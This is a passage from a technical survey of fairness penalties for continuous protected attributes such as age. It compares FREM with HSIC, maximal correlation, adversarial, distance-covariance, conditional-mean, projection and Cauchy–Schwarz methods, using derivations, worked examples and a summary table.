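The formulas offer a possible explanation for both results. The printed Epanechnikov kernel is proportional to 1 − ‖z − z′‖² when the width is 1. Because each row of the matrix A sums to zero, the squared distance for person i then simplifies to

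1.5 × ‖Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Zⱼ‖²,

which depends only on the difference between mean representations. With a linear head, equal means are enough to make the GDP gap zero, so this kernel could do well on Communities and Crime without making the distributions equal. If the code instead set negative kernel values to zero, as is usual for Epanechnikov kernels, the sum under the square root could become negative, which would cause numerical errors.

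Either way, the similar results don't show that the kernels protect later heads equally well, because all the tests used a linear head. A nonlinear head could use differences that a comparison of means doesn't detect.

Kong and colleagues also varied the width σ of the Gaussian representation kernel, with the smoothing width γ fixed at 0.05. They found similar trade-offs at σ = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, perhaps because they had rescaled the inputs. These values span less than a factor of two, so results could still be much worse at σ = 0.1 or σ = 10.

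### How independent the measures are

FREM's main measure of success, the GDP estimate, smooths predictions over the attribute with a kernel, much as its training penalty smooths representations. If predictions changed quickly with age and the changes cancelled within a few years, both could miss them. The HGR estimate also relies on smoothed densities. The mutual information estimate uses distances between nearest neighbours instead of a smoothing kernel, so FREM's lead on it is the most useful check.

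The mutual information figures also have problems. Kong and colleagues tested their stability by resampling the test data with replacement 1,000 times. On Communities and Crime, the resampled averages were 0.076 for FREM and 0.152 for Reg-GDP, compared with 0.022 and 0.078 in the main results. Resampling with replacement puts exact copies of some communities in each sample, which can inflate a nearest-neighbour estimate of dependence. The standard deviations ranged from 0.004 to 0.021 across methods. FREM's lead of 0.028 over Reg-HGR is larger than any of these, but not by much if the highest applies.

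The evidence about later heads is less direct. On all four datasets, FREM's representations had less mutual information with the attribute at a given accuracy than those of Reg-GDP and Reg-HGR. But Kong and colleagues measured this with a scikit-learn function that compares the attribute with one coordinate of the representation at a time, so it can miss information that is only present in a combination of coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is random noise and the second is the same noise plus a small multiple of age. Each coordinate alone contains almost no information about age, but their difference determines it exactly.

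Training new heads on a fixed encoder would be a better test. Louizos and colleagues did this for two groups, as did Deka and Sutherland, but Kong and colleagues report no such experiment for FREM. No independent team appears to have published a replication of their results.

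## Other ways to penalise dependence on a continuous attribute

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence on age without first estimating the distribution of representations at every age, as FREM must. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) describes HSIC as an MMD between the joint distribution, which pairs each person's representation with their own age, and the product distribution, which pairs it with the age of a randomly chosen person. If representations are independent of age, the two distributions are equal and HSIC is zero.

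### Computing HSIC

HSIC uses the representation kernel k and a second kernel ℓ, which measures how similar two attribute values are. For a batch of n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k̃(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ℓ̃(Sᵢ, Sⱼ).

The tildes stand for centring, which subtracts the row and column means from each entry of a similarity matrix and adds back the overall mean. HSIC is large when people of similar ages also tend to have similar representations. Computing it for a batch of 1,024 takes about a million multiplications, compared with about a billion for FREM's closed form.

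*Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) used HSIC to penalise dependence between S and the predictions of kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function by solving one system of linear equations. The penalty only adds a term to that system, so a developer can try many values of λ without gradient descent. S can be a vector, so a single penalty can cover gender and race together. In a toy example, a penalised model that used S as an input was as fair as an unpenalised model that did not use S, and its error was about 30% lower.

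As with MMD, the kernels determine what HSIC detects. With a linear kernel on the predictions, it detects only differences in their mean. Li and colleagues point out that predicted incomes could then have the same mean for men and women but a larger spread for one gender, so that the top 10% of predicted earners are all of that gender. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. Its size depends on the kernel widths and the units of measurement, so Li and colleagues also propose a normalised version that is less sensitive to both.

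### How HSIC relates to bins and smoothing

HSIC is closely related to the binned and smoothed penalties. The derivation below doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here, but it uses only the definitions.

Draw two people independently, with attribute values S and S′. As with two groups, the squared MMD between the joint and product distributions has three terms. Averaging over representations at fixed attribute values turns them into

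E[ℓ(S, S′) ⟨μ_S, μ_S′⟩] + E[ℓ(S, S′)] ‖μ‖² − 2 E[ℓ(S, S′) ⟨μ_S, μ⟩],

where μ_s and μ are the mean embeddings at attribute value s and overall, as before. The terms combine into

HSIC = E[ℓ(S, S′) ⟨μ_S − μ, μ_S′ − μ⟩].

The inner product is positive when the distributions at two ages differ from the population's in similar ways. HSIC averages this inner product over pairs of people, giving more weight to pairs close in age.

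Suppose ℓ is 1/pⱼ for two people in the same bin j, where pⱼ is the bin's share of the population, and zero for people in different bins. HSIC then equals

Σⱼ pⱼ ‖μⱼ − μ‖²,

which is the binned penalty with squared MMD. If ℓ is simply 1 for people in the same bin, the weights become pⱼ², so small bins count for much less. With two groups, this version equals 2p²(1 − p)² times their squared MMD. The factor is 0.125 when the groups are the same size but only 0.016 when they are split 90/10.

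The squared smoothed penalty corresponds to another choice of ℓ. Let T be the age at the centre of a smoothing window, and let q(T) be the average of K(T, S) over the population. Expanding the squared distance in each window and averaging over T gives HSIC with

ℓ(s, s′) = E_T[K(T, s) K(T, s′) / q(T)²].

This kernel treats two ages as similar if many windows give weight to both. When ages are evenly spread and K is Gaussian with width γ, ℓ is nearly Gaussian with width √2 γ, except near the youngest and oldest ages. Ordinary HSIC with an age width of about 7 years is therefore close to a constant multiple of the squared version of FREM's penalty with γ = 5 years. If age runs from 0 to 1, HSIC is about 3.5γ times the squared penalty, so with γ = 0.05 it would need a λ about 5.6 times as large to have the same effect.

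The two penalties differ more when ages are unevenly spread, because ordinary HSIC doesn't divide by q(T)². Suppose 80-year-olds are a tenth as common as 40-year-olds. With narrow kernels, a deviation at age 80 counts about a tenth as much as the same deviation at age 40 in FREM's squared penalty, but only about a hundredth as much in HSIC. HSIC can therefore replace smoothing in the middle of the age range with less computation, but it protects the oldest people poorly.

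### Nearest neighbours

Statisticians have studied the same target for other purposes. Deb, Ghosal and Sen (2020), in *Measuring Association on Topological Spaces Using Kernels and Geometric Graphs*, define a measure of association that, with Z and S as its two variables, is

E‖μ_S − μ‖² / V,

where V is the kernel variance. The numerator is what the squared smoothed penalty estimates. With a characteristic kernel, the ratio is zero only if Z is independent of S, and 1 only if S determines Z exactly.

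They estimate the numerator without bins or a smoothing width, by taking the average similarity between each person's representation and those of the people nearest in age, then subtracting the average over all pairs. They prove that the estimated ratio converges to the true one even with a single neighbour per person.

This estimate contains no self-pairs, so its numerator averages exactly zero when Z is independent of S. But it is noisy when it uses few neighbours. In the earlier example of a one-number normal representation with σ = 1, the random error in a batch of 1,024 has a standard deviation of about 0.011 with one neighbour, ten times that with ten bins. Choosing the number of neighbours involves the same trade-off as choosing γ. The age range widens automatically where people are scarce, which is an advantage.

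Deb and colleagues propose the ratio for measuring and testing dependence, not for training. A developer could still use the numerator as a penalty, because the neighbours depend only on ages and so stay fixed while the encoder changes.

### Maximal correlation

*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) penalises the HGR coefficient between the prediction and the attribute. Computing it exactly would require searching over all transformations of both variables, so the paper uses a differentiable upper bound that a network can estimate on mini-batches.

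The bound comes from linear algebra. If p(u, s) is the joint density of prediction and attribute, HGR is the second-largest singular value of

p(u, s) / √(p(u) p(s)).

The largest singular value is always 1, so the sum of the squares of all the singular values, minus 1, is at least HGR². This quantity is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Estimating it requires a joint density, which is feasible for one score and one attribute, but for a 50-number representation the density would have 51 dimensions.

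Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that if everyone in a sample has a different age, some transformation of age matches every score exactly, so the sample HGR is 1 even when scores are independent of age. They add that practical versions avoid this by restricting the transformations, for example with a density estimate or a neural network, but that the result then depends on technical settings that are hard to interpret.

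HGR also doesn't measure the size of a disparity. In the earlier example, people aged 25, 35, 50 and 70 had scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. HGR is 1 because age determines the score. If the scores were 0.29, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.29, the GDP gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.01, but HGR would still be 1. Giuliani and colleagues add that HGR doesn't distinguish differences in mean predictions from differences in spread, which may have an acceptable cause.

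Their alternative, GeDI, measures how strongly predictions follow a combination of functions that the user picks, such as age and age squared. With age alone, it equals |Cov(S, Ŷ)| / Var(S), the absolute slope of a straight line fitted to the scores. In the four-age example, this slope is only 0.0017 per year, so this version barely detects the peak in middle age. Adding age squared would reveal it. The user chooses these functions explicitly, whereas a wide smoothing kernel imposes a similar restriction that a developer may not notice.

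Störck and colleagues tested a network with an HGR penalty. On Communities and Crime, the network beat their own method on the HGR coefficient when the penalty was strong. On income data from Montana, it did worse than the kernel methods even on the HGR coefficient.

### Adversaries that predict the attribute

The adversary is a classifier when there are two groups, but for a continuous attribute an obvious choice is a regression network trained to predict S by minimising squared error.

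Such an adversary can miss strong dependence because it can at best predict the average age of people with a given representation. In the four-age example, people who score 0.1 are 47.5 years old on average, and those who score 0.5 are 42.5. The adversary therefore explains only 2% of the variance in age, although the score perfectly separates people aged 35 or 50 from those aged 25 or 70. An adversary that assigns a probability to each age band would detect this pattern, but it would require dividing age into bins.

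Adversarial training is also less predictable than training with a closed-form penalty. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) note in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that results can depend heavily on the optimisation settings and the adversary's architecture.

### Distance covariance and several attributes

A model can satisfy parity for age and for gender separately and still discriminate against combinations of the two, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose the four combinations of age group and gender are equally common, and a lender approves all older women and younger men but no one else. Half of each age group and half of each gender get loans, but the lender refuses every older man.

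*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) penalises dependence using distance covariance. This is the average, over all pairs of people, of the centred distance between their predictions multiplied by the centred distance between their attributes. It is zero only when predictions and attributes are independent. As Deb and colleagues note, it corresponds to a particular kernel, so it is a form of HSIC with no kernel width to set.

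One version of distance covariance puts all the protected attributes into a single vector and measures distances between these vectors. Another, joint distance covariance, treats the attributes as separate variables but makes stronger assumptions when they depend on each other. Both accept any mix of categorical and continuous attributes, and their computation grows with the square of the sample size.

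Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem on COMPAS. When they penalised only the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian people, that difference shrank, but differences by gender and among the more detailed ethnic groups remained. When they penalised all the attributes together, average predicted reoffending rates were similar across every combination of gender and ethnicity, though accuracy fell. They choose λ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' prediction distributions.

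Even without a kernel width, the developer still has to choose how to scale the attributes. If age is in years and gender is 0 or 1, two people 30 years apart are at a distance of 30 if they have the same gender and 30.02 if they don't. Without rescaling, gender therefore has almost no effect on the penalty.

### Regressing predictions on the attribute

Smoothing becomes impractical with many attributes, because few people have similar values on all of them. For independent, evenly spread attributes with γ = 0.1, a batch of 1,024 has an effective sample size of about 363 per window with one attribute, 129 with two and 6 with five. With ten, most windows would be empty.

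Petrulionyte and colleagues avoid windows by training a second network to predict the model's output from the protected attributes. With squared error, the best such network outputs m(s), the mean prediction at attribute value s. Their penalty, DPVar, is the variance of m(S). It is zero when mean predictions are the same at every attribute value, and its square root is at least the GDP gap. In the four-age example, DPVar is 0.04, and its square root, 0.20, equals the GDP gap.

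The second network has to keep up as the main model changes. One solver, FBO, alternates between refitting the second network and updating the main model. Its fairness gradient is

2λ E[(m(S) − m̄) × gradient of Ŷ],

which lowers predictions at attribute values where the mean is too high and raises them where it is too low. The other solver, ITD, takes several training steps on the second network and differentiates through them, which uses more time and memory.

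They tested both solvers on 21 tabular datasets with between 3 and 20 continuous attributes treated as protected. They chose these attributes because they helped predict the outcome and because other inputs carried information about them, so the attributes were not necessarily sensitive in real life. At three limits on DPVar, ITD most often had the lowest error among the methods that met the limit. FBO came second at the tightest and loosest limits, and a version of the GDP penalty narrowly beat FBO at the middle one.

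That GDP penalty was at a disadvantage because Petrulionyte and colleagues reduced the attributes to two dimensions before applying it. They did this because the original version evaluates a grid with 18 values per attribute, which for ten attributes means 3.6 trillion points. FREM doesn't need a grid, because it centres its windows on people, but with ten attributes those windows would still be nearly empty.

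The Communities and Crime experiment used a profile of ten population shares covering race, age, birthplace and English proficiency. FBO, ITD and an HSIC penalty had the lowest errors over most of the range. The HSIC penalty did about as well as the new methods even though it used linear kernels, which can detect only linear trends. The benchmark is therefore little evidence of how HSIC would perform with Gaussian kernels.

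DPVar constrains only mean predictions, not their spread or the representation behind them. In principle, a developer could extend the idea by regressing random Fourier features of Z on S. The sum of the fitted means' variances over the features would approximate E‖μ_S − μ‖², the target of the squared smoothed penalty. The second network would replace the smoothing window, so the developer would tune its architecture instead of γ.

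### Null-space projection

Störck and colleagues remove information about the attribute instead of adding a penalty. Their method has three steps:

1. Use ridge regression to predict the attribute from the features.
2. Project the features onto the directions perpendicular to the regression weights, so that this regression no longer predicts anything.
3. Repeat on the projected features until the model is fair enough.

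They do this in the feature space of a Gaussian kernel by transforming the kernel matrix directly. Any kernel method can then train on the new matrix. The number of repetitions replaces λ, and they used up to 85 repetitions on Communities and Crime.

Repeatedly projecting the original inputs eventually increased the error without making predictions fairer, whereas projecting in the kernel's feature space kept improving the results. On the Montana income data, support vector regression with the projected kernel gave the best trade-offs of the methods plotted, especially when fairness was measured by GDP. On Communities and Crime, its trade-off was slightly better when little information had been removed, but HSIC and HGR penalties achieved a better trade-off on the HGR coefficient when fairness was enforced strongly.

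Even a complete projection wouldn't guarantee independence. It would make every remaining feature uncorrelated with age, but a feature that peaks in middle age can be uncorrelated with age and still depend on it. The method accepts several protected attributes, so a developer could add age squared as a second one. Störck and colleagues protected both the Black and white shares of each community's population, which gave a slightly better trade-off for the white share than protecting the Black share alone.

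Each repetition takes about n³ operations, and the kernel matrix takes up n² memory. A standard approximation to the matrix inverse reduced the computation but not the memory, with little change in the results.

In the same paper, Störck and colleagues report a rare independent test of FREM. It didn't outperform their other baselines, and kernel ridge regression with an HSIC penalty did better than FREM. This result is hard to attribute to the penalty, because they used FREM with a neural network and HSIC with a kernel method whose basic settings they had tuned. They also used one smoothing width, γ = 0.05, and one representation width, σ = 1, on every dataset. The comparison with the HGR penalty is more even, since both used the same network design. FREM didn't do better there either, which conflicts with Kong and colleagues' results on tabular data.

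### Methods that still need groups

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar projection to neural networks, but only for discrete groups. It converts each representation into random Fourier features, averages them within each group, and removes the directions in which the averages differ. The prediction head receives only what is left. The paper uses HSIC to check how much dependence remains, and on the text dataset Moji, HSIC fell after the projection.

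They prove that, under an assumption about how the groups differ, the cleaned representation is independent of the group in this feature space and the MMD between any two groups is zero. They also offer versions that remove differences in covariance and higher moments, because without that assumption, groups with equal average features can still differ in other ways.

Applying KINDER to age would require dividing ages into bins, and differences within each bin would remain. But KINDER keeps running averages over many batches, so its estimates for narrow bins could be less noisy than a penalty computed from one batch. This might allow more bins than the MMD penalty can use, although the averages would lag behind the encoder as it changes.

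Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, also work with groups. Their penalty on predictions uses the same three average similarities as MMD² but combines their logarithms:

log(within group 1) + log(within group 2) − 2 log(between groups).

For the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2} with σ = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is 0.627 and MMD² is 0.432. When the second sample is {11, 12}, MMD² has levelled off at 1.607, but the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is about 102 and still grows with distance, so it can guide training at distances where MMD can't.

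Liu and colleagues prove that for normal distributions the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the KL divergence, and they present this tightness as an advantage. But a smaller value alone doesn't make a penalty better, since dividing the KL divergence by ten would also make it smaller. They also argue that the penalty is robust to differences in scale, but an encoder can still lower it by shrinking its representations. For example, dividing the numbers in {0, 1} and {1, 2} by 10 reduces both the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty and MMD² to about 0.010.

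In tests with binary protected attributes on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, they report better demographic parity and equal opportunity than earlier penalties, with competitive accuracy. A developer could compare each of FREM's weighted samples with the whole sample in the same way, because the formula needs only weighted averages of the kernel.

### Choosing among them

Kong and colleagues compared FREM with HGR and adversarial penalties, and Störck and colleagues compared it with HSIC and HGR. There appears to be no published comparison of FREM with distance covariance, conditional-mean regression, KINDER or the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty. The table leaves out λ, which most of the methods share.

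| Method | Continuous attribute | What it equalises | Main settings | Several attributes | Tested against FREM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREM | Yes | Full distribution | σ and γ | A few at most | – |
| HSIC | Yes | Full distribution, or means with a linear kernel | Two kernel widths | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Full distribution | σ, number of neighbours | Yes | No |
| Maximal correlation | Yes | Full distribution | Density estimate or networks | Not in the 2019 version | Yes |
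| Adversary | Yes | Depends on its training loss | Architecture, learning rates | Yes | Yes |
| Distance covariance | Yes | Full distribution | Scaling of attributes | Yes | No |
| Conditional-mean regression | Yes | Means | Second network | Yes | No |
| Null-space projection | Yes | Removes correlation with the attribute | Ridge penalty, repetitions | Yes | On the same datasets |
| KINDER | Only with bins | Means of random features, or higher moments | σ, number of features | Yes | No |
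| Cauchy–Schwarz | Only with bins | Full distribution | σ | Yes, as groups | No |
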